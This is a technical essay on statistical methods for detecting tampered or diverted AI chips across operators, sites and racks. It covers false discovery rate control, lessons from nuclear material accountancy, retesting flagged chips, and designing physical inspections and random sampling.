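A better rule compares each operator's count with the number expected for its size. If each operator should have at most a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged in a month, it takes 49 alarms to flag the large operator and two to flag the small one. This treats honest operators equally but makes a dishonest large one harder to detect, since it could have about 18 real alarms a month without standing out. A reasonable compromise is to apply one cut-off to all chips when choosing what to inspect, and to adjust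 for size only when judging the operator.

Operators could also exploit how the verifier groups chips. If a company shifts all its million chips by 0.01 standard deviations, its combined score is 10. If it holds the chips through 100 subsidiaries of 10,000 each, every subsidiary scores only 1. The verifier should therefore group chips by ultimate owner and fix the groups before it sees the results.

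### Why a limit on false chips does not protect operators

Even with an FDR of 10% among chips, a very high share of the operators accused can be innocent. In the earlier example of 1,000 crudely altered chips at one site, BH also raised about 110 false alarms at the other 99 sites. Each of those sites has about a 67% chance of at least one flag, so the verifier finds flagged chips at about 67 sites, of which 66 are innocent. If every site belongs to a different operator, nearly 99% of the operators under suspicion are innocent.

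The false discovery rate can be low among chips but high among operators, because real discoveries tend to cluster while false ones scatter. A thousand real discoveries at one site count as a thousand chips but only one operator. To limit false accusations against operators, the verifier has to control an error rate calculated over operators.

Benjamini and Heller (2007) took this approach for brain imaging, where researchers test single points but report whole regions. Their method tests the regions first, controls the FDR among them, and then looks for individual points inside each flagged region. It can also weight regions differently. Weighting operators by their number of chips would be a mistake here, because wrongly accusing a small company would then barely count toward the error rate.

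In later work, Benjamini and Heller tested whether at least a given number of hypotheses in a group are false. This could be useful when a penalty requires more than an isolated incident. To test whether at least five chips in a 72-chip rack have been tampered with, the verifier can leave out the four smallest p-values and apply the Simes test to the other 68, so a single extreme reading cannot cause the rack to be flagged.

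Looking only inside flagged groups can raise the average error rate well above the level the verifier set. Suppose nobody has tampered with any chips, and the verifier runs BH separately in each of the 139,000 racks with q = 10%. About 13,900 racks will contain at least one flagged chip, and all of those flags are false alarms. The false discovery proportion is 100% in these racks and 0% in the others, so it averages 10% across all racks. But if the verifier reports only the racks with flagged chips, the average in its report is 100%. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011) describes how an average error rate across groups gets worse when researchers use the same data to select which groups to report.

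Their correction lowers the limit inside the selected groups. If the verifier selects R groups out of G, it runs BH in each of them with a limit of

q × R/G.

If it selects 10 of the 139,000 racks, the limit inside each rack is 0.00072%, and the first chip flagged in a rack needs a p-value of 10⁻⁷ or lower. The share of false alarms among flagged chips, averaged over the selected racks, then stays below 10% in the long run.

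Even this average may not satisfy an individual operator, because if the verifier reports on ten operators, one list could be entirely wrong while the other nine are entirely right. Benjamini and Bogomolov mention a stricter goal, limiting the expected error in the worst group. They do not pursue it because researchers usually care only about the promising groups, but a regulator has to care about every operator.

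The p-filter controls the FDR for chips and groups at the same time. According to *The p-filter* (2015), a discovery must have an individual p-value below one threshold, and its group must have a Simes p-value below another. Both thresholds are computed from the data. If every chip forms its own group, the p-filter reduces to BH, so it requires at least the same conditions as BH.

In the example with 1,000 crudely altered chips, the site threshold would be a Simes p-value of about 0.001, which each innocent site has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. On roughly nine days out of ten, the verifier would flag chips only at the guilty site, with about one false alarm among them. The extra filter loses few detections when tampering is scattered. With one altered chip at each of the 100 sites, shifted by 5 standard deviations, the p-filter finds nearly as many as BH.

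The p-filter also works with several groupings at once, and these need not be nested. For example, a verifier could group the same chips by operator and by reseller, and limit the share of false suspicions in each grouping.

With more than two levels, the groups form a tree, with operators at the top, then sites, racks and chips. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017) develops error rates for each level of such a tree and compares its strategies with BH, the Benjamini–Bogomolov method and the p-filter. The verifier starts at the top and tests only the branches below a flagged group. The fewer groups it flags at each level, the stricter the limit at the next. If it flags 2 of 20 operators, and then 1 of 5 sites belonging to one of them, the limit for testing that site's racks is 10% × 2/20 × 1/5, or 0.2%.

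A tree of tests can find only the tampering that its top-level test detects. If the verifier used Stouffer's method for whole operators, the chip that reads 7 would barely change the sum, and the verifier would not go on to test the operator's sites. With the Simes test, a site of 100,000 chips containing that chip has a p-value of about 10⁻⁷, easily low enough to flag the site for further testing. The Simes test on individual chips would miss the rack whose 72 chips are each shifted by 1, but the verifier can add up the readings within each rack first and apply the Simes test to the racks' p-values. The verifier can run both versions, with half of q for each.

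### What nuclear inspectors found

Nuclear inspectors have faced the choice of level for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and one of its main tools is bookkeeping. For a defined area and period, Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, give the basic equation:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + net inflow − closing inventory.

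If nobody has taken any material, a nuclear plant's material balance should be zero apart from measurement error. Dividing the plant into smaller areas, or the year into shorter periods, makes each balance more precise but leaves more balances to test. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) examines this trade-off, which is much like the one between judging chips and judging sites. *Material Balance Areas and Frequencies For Large Reprocessing Plants* notes that frequent balances over small areas each have little uncertainty, but that "trickle diversion" would still be hard to detect.

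Avenhaus and Zamir present a theorem from 1986 that gives a surprisingly simple answer. Suppose the operator wants to divert a fixed total amount M and can divide it among the balances in any way. The inspector wants the test with the best detection probability against the worst possible division. If the measurement errors are jointly normal, this test uses only the sum of all the balances, and its detection probability is

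Φ(M/σ − z),

where σ is the standard deviation of the sum, z is the threshold set by the false alarm rate, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Subdividing the balance gains nothing.

In the simplest case, all balances are independent and equally precise, and the operator's safest plan is to take the same amount from each. The most powerful test against that plan is the sum of the balances. Because this sum depends only on the total taken, the operator cannot improve its chances by dividing the total differently. When some balances are less precise than others, the operator takes more where the errors are larger.

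The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The operator gains nothing from taking less than M and nothing extra from taking more. It chooses its plan at the start and cannot change it. The inspector knows the size and correlation of all measurement errors, and raises an alarm only at the end because early detection is assumed to have no value.

A test that is best against the worst plan can also do badly against other plans. Gupta (1983), in *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure*, reports simulations of a large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. The workshop compared statistical tests over 35 balance periods. Testing each period separately detected a loss of about 30 kilograms with a probability between 19% and 100%, depending on when the loss began and how long it lasted. A single test of the total at the end detected it with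 a probability of 52% in every case.

The workshop then increased the errors in measuring the plant's throughput about fivefold, and the total test's detection probability fell from 52% to 9%. Part of this error was systematic, so it added up from period to period instead of averaging out. Errors in correlated readings within a rack add up in the same way.

A test for changes in the pattern of losses performed best in all 24 simulated cases. But Gupta notes that it could not detect a uniform loss that continued through every period.

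The theorem applies to chips only if tampering is divisible. A smuggler cannot take 1% of each of 100 chips the way an insider can take a few grams of plutonium from each of many batches. Stealing one chip out of 100 leaves 99 normal readings and one very abnormal one, the pattern that summing the readings detects worst. The theorem is more relevant to tampering that an operator can spread thinly, such as a firmware change that hides a little forbidden computing on every chip. Even then, the tamperer does not have to reach a fixed total.

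Another difference is that plutonium obeys a conservation law, so the discrepancies in honest bookkeeping average zero. No such law fixes the average ping delay or temperature at a site. Chip inventories come closest to nuclear accounting, with the advantage that inspectors can count chips exactly and read their serial numbers. Inventory errors come from outdated records and probably don't follow a bell curve.

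Nuclear inspectors have also found it difficult to judge at a higher level. *Detecting Nuclear Material Diversion At The State-level* (Norman and Baute, 2021) reports that the IAEA's procedures draw a conclusion for each material balance area and period, although the legal obligation covers the whole state. Attempts to combine the balances were ineffective, partly because the periods of different facilities did not coincide. The agency has instead tried analyzing the flows and inventories of a state's whole fuel cycle together. Chip verifiers could have the same problem if sites count their chips on different dates, because chips shipped between two counts may appear at both sites or at neither.

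The comparison with nuclear verification still has some value. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers it plausible that nuclear and AI verification both involve nationwide inventories of dual-use items, sensitive information and well-resourced adversaries. But he thinks states are less willing to accept costly verification for AI at present. He also notes that an earlier IAEA system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Similarly, better ways of combining evidence from registered chips would not reveal an unregistered data center.

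### Matching the test to the suspect

The level at which tampering shows up often depends on who could have ordered it. A technician may have access to one rack, while a company's management can change the firmware at all of its sites. NPPP (2014) makes a similar distinction for nuclear plants, between diversion by states and theft by insiders. Insiders may steal slowly, and Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, calls for a quantitative and timely way to detect such protracted theft.

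Which chips the verifier should use for comparison also depends on who is suspected of tampering. If the suspect is one employee, the verifier can use chips in other racks at the same site, but if the suspect is a government, the verifier needs chips in other countries.

The party held responsible may be different again. Under a licence, an operator may have to answer for a theft by an employee. Under nuclear safeguards agreements, the state is responsible. The IAEA's Board can find a state in non-compliance without proof that nuclear material was diverted, if the agency cannot verify that none was (VCDNP, 2022). A chip treaty with such a clause would put the burden of unexplained alarms on the state. The verifier would then need to be especially careful with site-level and country-level scores, where harmless differences are easiest to mistake for tampering.

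| Suspected pattern | Who could have ordered it | Level and method | Who would probably be held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few chips missing or strongly altered | A thief, an employee or a reseller | Chips, with BH, and the p-filter before naming operators | The thief, and the operator if it failed to guard or report the chips |
| One server or rack altered | A technician, or a customer who rents the whole machine | Servers and racks, with Stouffer's or Fisher's method | The operator, unless its records point to the customer |
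| A small share of a site's chips moderately altered | The site's management or a large customer | Sites, with higher criticism, then inspection of the highest readings | The operator, once inspectors have found altered chips |
| Every chip at a site slightly altered | The site's management or the operator | Sites, with Stouffer's method, allowing for normal differences between sites | The operator, but only with evidence beyond the score |
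| The same change at all of an operator's sites | The operator's senior management | Operators, compared with similar chips owned by others | The operator |
| The same change across many operators in one country | The government, or whoever supplied the firmware | Countries, compared with the same chip models elsewhere, plus an examination of the firmware | The state under a treaty, or the supplier if its firmware was the cause |

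## Repeating the tests and investigating flagged chips

The limits on false alarms discussed so far apply to one round of tests, but the verifier runs a new round every day. In a fleet with no tampered chips, running BH daily with q = 10% flags at least one chip on about 36 days a year, for a total of about 45 false alarms.

Real tampering doesn't bring the yearly share of false alarms down to 10% either. Suppose the fleet starts the year with 100 tampered chips, inspectors remove each one as soon as the test flags it, and readings vary independently from day to day. The verifier flags nearly all of the 100 within two weeks, along with about a dozen untampered chips. Over the rest of the year, it flags more than 40 more untampered chips. More than a third of the year's alarms are therefore false, even though the daily FDR never exceeds 10%.

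False alarms can also contribute to alarm fatigue, which *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection* (Krönert, Célisse and Hattab, 2023) describes as staff missing alarms, ignoring them or responding late because they receive too many.

### A testing budget that discoveries replenish

Online FDR control limits the share of discoveries that are false alarms over a whole sequence of tests, even though the results of later tests are still unknown. The verifier spends part of a budget on each test, and each discovery adds to the budget. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) reviews the main methods, including LORD.

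For the example fleet, let the null hypothesis on each day be that nobody has tampered with any chip. The verifier runs BH at a level α_t chosen for day t, and the day counts as a discovery if BH flags at least one chip. LORD requires that after any number of days T,

(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T) / (number of discoveries, or 1 if there are none) ≤ q.

The sum in the numerator is the largest number of false discoveries the verifier should expect, so the rule limits the estimated share of discoveries that are false, as BH does within one day. The rule controls the FDR if the p-values of clean days are independent of all others and an extra discovery never lowers a later threshold.

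Suppose q is 10% and the verifier starts with a budget of 0.05. It can spend this by setting

α_t = 0.05 / (t × (t + 1)),

because these amounts add up to 0.05 over an endless series of days. If the fleet is clean, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%. The cost of this protection is that the thresholds keep shrinking. The next table shows what happens to the chance of detecting a single tampered chip whose reading has shifted by five standard deviations.

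| Days since testing began, without a discovery | Level α_t for that day's BH run | p-value the chip needs | Chance of detecting it that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7% |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.7% |
| 365 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.7% |

Running BH at 10% every day would give a 27% chance each day. A discovery on day 365 would raise the next day's level back to 0.025, but after a quiet year the verifier is unlikely to make one. This loss of power is known as "α-death", and Rebjock and colleagues consider it the biggest practical problem in using FDR control for anomaly detection. Methods that estimate how many null hypotheses are true would not help, because according to Rebjock and colleagues they improve on LORD only when the share of real anomalies is large, typically above 50%.

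Calibration makes the problem worse. A conformal p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹³, the value needed on day 100, requires about two trillion clean records, which the fleet would take more than 500 years to produce.

The budget can also grow too large. In this example, each discovery after the first adds 0.1 to it, so a verifier that made 20 discoveries during a smuggling crackdown would have enough budget for about two false alarms afterwards. Researchers call it "piggybacking" when budget from earlier discoveries leads to a run of bad decisions.

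Rebjock and colleagues deal with both problems by letting the past fade. They multiply the weight of each past day by a factor δ, slightly below 1, for every day that passes. The verifier then keeps

(weighted sum of past thresholds) / (weighted number of discoveries + η) ≤ q,

where η is a constant that keeps the denominator above zero. If there are no discoveries and the threshold is the same every day, the weighted sum settles at α/(1 − δ). The verifier can therefore always afford a threshold of

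α = q × η × (1 − δ).

With q = 10%, η = 1 and δ = 0.99, this is 0.001 a day. A clean fleet would have a false alarm about once every three years, and the chance of detecting the lone tampered chip would stay at about 9% a day. If the chip's readings vary independently from day to day, the verifier would have about a 93% chance of finding it within a month.

The guarantee is weaker because it covers mainly recent decisions. With δ = 0.99, a decision loses half its weight in 69 days. An earlier proposal was to pause testing whenever the thresholds became too low. Rebjock and colleagues object that this would ignore even the most extreme readings during the pause, and that nobody has proved that the FDR stays under control after testing restarts.

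Krönert and colleagues start from a different error rate, the modified FDR:

expected number of false alarms / expected number of all alarms.

Unlike the ordinary FDR, this rate carries over from short periods to long ones. If the expected number of false alarms is at most 10% of the expected number of alarms each week, the same holds for the year, because both expected numbers add up across weeks. Their method applies BH to a stretch of the series at an adjusted level and tunes the size of the calibration set to match. They assume that all normal observations are independent and follow the same distribution, which they acknowledge is strong. This would rarely hold for chips that age, heat up and receive updates.

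The modified FDR, like the positive false discovery rate, is 100% in a clean fleet under any rule that ever raises an alarm. The memory-decay method or a fixed limit on the number of false alarms seems more suitable for a fleet that is probably clean most of the time.

### Daily, weekly or monthly rounds

Testing less often reduces the number of false lists and doesn't require a budget. The verifier can collect several days of readings from each chip, add them up with Stouffer's method and run BH once on the totals. If a chip's random variation is independent from day to day, the verifier can also detect smaller shifts this way.

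| Period | False lists per year in a clean fleet, q = 10% | Daily shift at which a single tampered chip has a 50% chance of detection | Longest wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 36 | 5.6 standard deviations | 1 day |
| Week | 5 | 2.1 | 7 days |
| Month | 1.2 | 1.0 | 30 days |

Rebjock and colleagues reject batching for ordinary monitoring because it delays decisions. Delay matters for chips too, since a smuggler could move a diverted chip a long way in a month.

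A verifier can run BH at 1% every day and at 10% on the monthly totals. A clean fleet would then produce about five false lists a year. The daily run still has a 16% chance of detecting a lone chip shifted by five standard deviations, and the monthly run catches weaker tampering that lasts. A running total carried over from day to day could avoid the fixed wait for the monthly totals. Krönert and colleagues mention such methods but leave them out because they study anomalies that affect only one observation, whereas most tampering would last longer.

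Harmless differences also add up over long periods. If an unusual cable route raises a chip's daily reading by 0.2 standard deviations, its total score is 1.1 too high after a month and 3.8 too high after a year. Subtracting the chip's own long-term average would correct this, but would also hide any tampering that began before the records did.

### One case for each fault

A chip with a broken sensor may fail the same test every day for a month. If the verifier counts this as 30 separate alarms, its statistics will be badly misleading. Suppose it flags 90 tampered chips and 10 defective ones on the same day. Inspectors remove the tampered chips at once, but the defective ones fail every day for 30 days before anyone finds the cause. The verifier then has 90 real alarms and 300 false ones on record, so 77% of its alarms are false, although only 10% of the flagged chips had not been tampered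 with.

The simplest remedy is to open a case when a chip first raises an alarm and attach later alarms of the same kind to that case. One case can also cover many chips. After a power failure, 100,000 missing replies from one site would form a single case, unless some chips stayed silent after the others recovered.

In an online method, the budget grows with every alarm, real or false, so a defective chip that fails daily would keep replenishing it and allow more false alarms elsewhere. These repeated failures also violate the assumption that clean days are independent. The verifier should therefore remove chips with open cases from the daily fleet-wide test and handle them separately.

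An explained fault should exempt a chip only temporarily. The verifier can set a repair date and return the chip to normal testing afterwards. If the chip raises a different kind of alarm, the verifier should open a new case immediately, since a broken temperature sensor, for example, does not explain a failed identity check.

### Retesting a flagged chip

The easiest way to begin an investigation is to check the records. An update, a repair or a network fault may explain the alarm, and alarms that share a site, a start time and a firmware version probably have the same cause. The verifier should treat an explanation from the operator's own logs as provisional until an independent record or a later test supports it.

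Suppose the verifier uses a cut-off of 10⁻⁵, so that a day's list contains about 100 false flags and about 77 of 100 tampered chips. It then gives every chip on the list a second test with a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection probability of 90%. If the two tests are independent, about one false flag and 69 tampered chips remain, and the precision rises from 44% to 99%.

A retest lets the verifier flag chips on weaker evidence in the first test. If the verifier can investigate 1,000 false alarms a year and uses only one test, α can be at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the test detects 50% of tampered chips. If an automatic retest removes 99% of false flags before investigation, α can be 100 times as high. The first test then detects 83% of tampered chips, and about 75% are still flagged after the retest.

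The verifier must judge the retest by the new reading alone. The list contains the most extreme readings of 10 million chips, so many of them are high by chance, and those chips will read normal on the retest. Suppose an untampered chip read 4.3 standard deviations above normal on the first day and exactly normal on the second. Combining both readings gives a score of 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.001, which looks suspicious only because the verifier selected the chip for its first reading.

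Repeating the same measurement helps only against errors that vary from one measurement to the next. If 20 of the 100 false flags come from permanent causes, such as manufacturing defects, those 20 chips will fail every retest. The first retest then leaves about 21 false flags instead of one, and ten more retests would still leave 20.

The second test must therefore measure something that the first cause does not affect.

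| First alarm | Innocent cause that persists | A check that measures something else |
|---|---|---|
| Slow ping | An indirect cable route | Seeing the chip on live video |
| Failed identity check | Damage to the stored key | Recognising the chip by its hardware |
| Open-enclosure signal | A broken switch | Looking at the enclosure and its seal |
| No reply | A dead chip or host computer | Having the chip sent in, or visiting the site |
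| Inventory mismatch | An outdated register | Shipping and repair records from other companies |

Tee and Happel's hardware fingerprint could serve for the second row. It does not use the cryptographic key stored on the chip, so a damaged key alone would not make it fail. However, it could not show whether the firmware was authentic, and it would need field tests on ageing and defective chips before a verifier could assume independent errors.

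Multiplying the two false alarm rates is justified only if the verifier has checked this independence. It can check by giving the second test to a sample of chips whose first alarm had a confirmed innocent cause. If 15 of 100 such chips fail, the second test's false alarm rate in the multiplication should be about 15%, even if only 1% of ordinary chips fail that test.

### From remote checks to site visits

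Most proposals for chip verification combine cheap checks of many chips with expensive checks of a few. Avellar and Grunewald propose monitoring ping delays continuously as a first check, using periodic video inspections for confirmation, and reserving site visits for high-risk exports and unexplained anomalies. They rate site visits as high in effectiveness and video as medium, because video is easier to stage.

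In the video walkthroughs they describe, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor asks to see particular racks and serial numbers. The auditor also makes unpredictable requests to confirm that the video is live. Discrepancies with the inventory or shipping records lead to further investigation.

At the start of a site visit, the company submits its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips against these records and report any discrepancies along with the company's explanations. Since somebody could forge a serial number, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and cryptographic attestation of a running chip as confirmation, which is another pair of tests that measure different things.

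They also propose **random return requests**. The regulator names a chip by its serial number, and the owner has to send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within, say, 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, leads to an investigation or a site visit.

The burden on owners might be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year among 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. At that rate, owners in the example fleet already replace 45,000 chips a year, and 3,000 return requests would add about 7%. The regulator could lend a replacement while the chip was away. But the receiving offices would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore,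 Thailand and Malaysia.

Return requests would also produce false alarms. If couriers or customs delayed 1% of honest returns, 3,000 requests a year would lead to 30 late chips. The regulator should agree with owners beforehand on what proof of dispatch excuses a delay.

CSET views some of these methods less favorably. Its researchers assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating chips electronically. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, says in an interview by Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), that only physical inspections and pings met all four of their criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). The others all fell short on security. Mail-in inspections closely resemble the random returns that Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective, so the two groups disagree about how much a mailed-in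 chip proves.

To compare the two remaining methods, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it should detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

Such a consistent result is plausible because a ping costs very little. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. If a network at that price could serve the example fleet, it would cost between 25 cents and $1.25 per chip per year. However, diverted chips detected per dollar measures how well a method generates leads, not how many honest operators come under suspicion. A slow ping is also weaker proof than an inspector's report, so pings still need the follow-up inspections that CSET recommends. CSET also wants a certified third party to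 run the servers, which would avoid conflicts of interest.

An international agreement would face greater mistrust than a licensing system, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, sets out design principles for that case. Guards, access controls and inspections have to ensure that monitoring devices are correctly wired and installed, but inspectors do not have to examine the inside of the chips. The design does not rely on seals, hardware fingerprints or signing keys as its only defence. Inspectors who found a broken seal or another faulty component would therefore have reason to check the other defences before deciding the case.

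The working paper also requires that only information agreed in advance leaves the facility. Confidential data must stay inside, even if encrypted. This protects trade secrets and users, but it limits what an investigator can ask for after an alarm. The parties would have to decide beforehand who may read which logs after an alarm, and where.

They would also need to agree on the possible outcomes of a case. Some investigations find neither a fault nor proof of tampering, so the outcomes should include "unresolved" as well as "innocent" and "tampered". Otherwise, the verifier would have to accuse or acquit some operators on weak evidence. The verifier could compare each operator's number of unresolved cases with the number expected for a fleet of its size and increase inspections if there were too many.

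The number of inspections may be a political compromise. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections offered opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

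Better screening can achieve as much as a larger inspection quota. If a year brings 100 ambiguous events, one of them a violation, and inspectors choose at random, three inspections have a 3% chance of covering the violation and seven have a 7% chance. If retests clear 90 of the innocent events without clearing the violation, the chances rise to 30% and 70%. Three inspections with screening are then more than four times as likely to cover the violation as seven without it.

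### When the inspection is wrong

Physical inspection can fail too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replicas of servers to deceive inspectors after the real machines had left. They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet, confirm that the equipment works and examine its labels for tampering.

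The inspectors' incentives also matter. NVIDIA requires buyers of its high-end servers to take part in inspections, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the inspectors are often local salespeople at NVIDIA and Super Micro, who gain from selling more. It adds, citing The New York Times, that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited outside auditors do some of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

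A passed inspection therefore lowers the suspicion without removing it. Suppose a flagged chip has a 50% chance of having been tampered with, and the inspection detects 80% of tampering and wrongly condemns 1% of untampered chips. If the chip passes, the remaining probability is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 17%.

This is still far higher than for an ordinary chip. For a chip that started with only a 1% chance, the probability after passing would be about 0.2%. The verifier should therefore inspect a chip more thoroughly when the earlier evidence against it was stronger, and use a different team for any repeat inspection.

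Inspectors who know that a chip has raised an alarm may also look harder for something wrong. The verifier can measure this by mixing unflagged chips into the list without telling inspectors which are which. If inspectors report tampering in three of 100 flagged chips and three of 100 unflagged ones, the reports reflect the inspectors' tendency to find tampering more than the accuracy of the alarms.

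### Inspecting chips that nobody flagged

Investigating flagged chips shows how many alarms are real. To estimate how much tampering the tests miss, the verifier also has to inspect a random sample of unflagged chips.

If a share p of the unflagged chips has been tampered with, and inspectors always recognise tampering, the chance of finding none in n random inspections is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose inspectors examine 3,000 chips and find nothing. The highest share compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

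(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.1%.

In a fleet of 10 million, 0.1% is 10,000 chips.

| Random inspections without a find | Upper 95% limit on the share tampered with | Chips in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Random inspections can therefore reveal mass diversion at moderate cost, but they cannot rule out a small operation. The upper limits are too low if inspections miss some tampering. If an inspection detects tampering with a probability of 80%, the upper limit after 3,000 clean inspections is 12,500 tampered chips instead of 10,000.

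Investigators can learn little from this result about how well the alarm system detects tampering. Suppose they confirm tampering in 60 flagged chips and find none in 3,000 random inspections. The system may have found every tampered chip in the fleet, or only 60 of 10,060 (0.6%). If the random inspections turn up even one tampered chip, that is strong evidence that the tests are missing many. The best estimate would then be that about 3,300 others escaped detection, with a 95% interval from about 80 to 19,000.

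The number of sites inspectors visit matters as much as the number of chips they check. If an operator has altered half the chips at one of 100 sites, checking 30 chips at every site would almost certainly reveal the tampering. Checking 300 chips at each of ten randomly chosen sites is more convenient and takes the same 3,000 inspections, but it would miss the altered site 90% of the time.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), international inspectors could begin physical inspections immediately if states grant them access to data centers. They would count the chips and install security cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. Random returns could supply part of the sample where access is difficult, but inspectors can't check a server's seals and sensors from a chip sent in by post.

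To measure the detection probability directly, the verifier could make known alterations to 100 chips, with the owners' consent, without telling the analysts which ones. If the system flags 60 of them, the detection probability for that kind of alteration is about 60%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 70%. This estimate is far more precise than one from 3,000 random inspections, but it covers only the kinds of tampering the verifier thought to imitate. A random inspection may also uncover something nobody expected.
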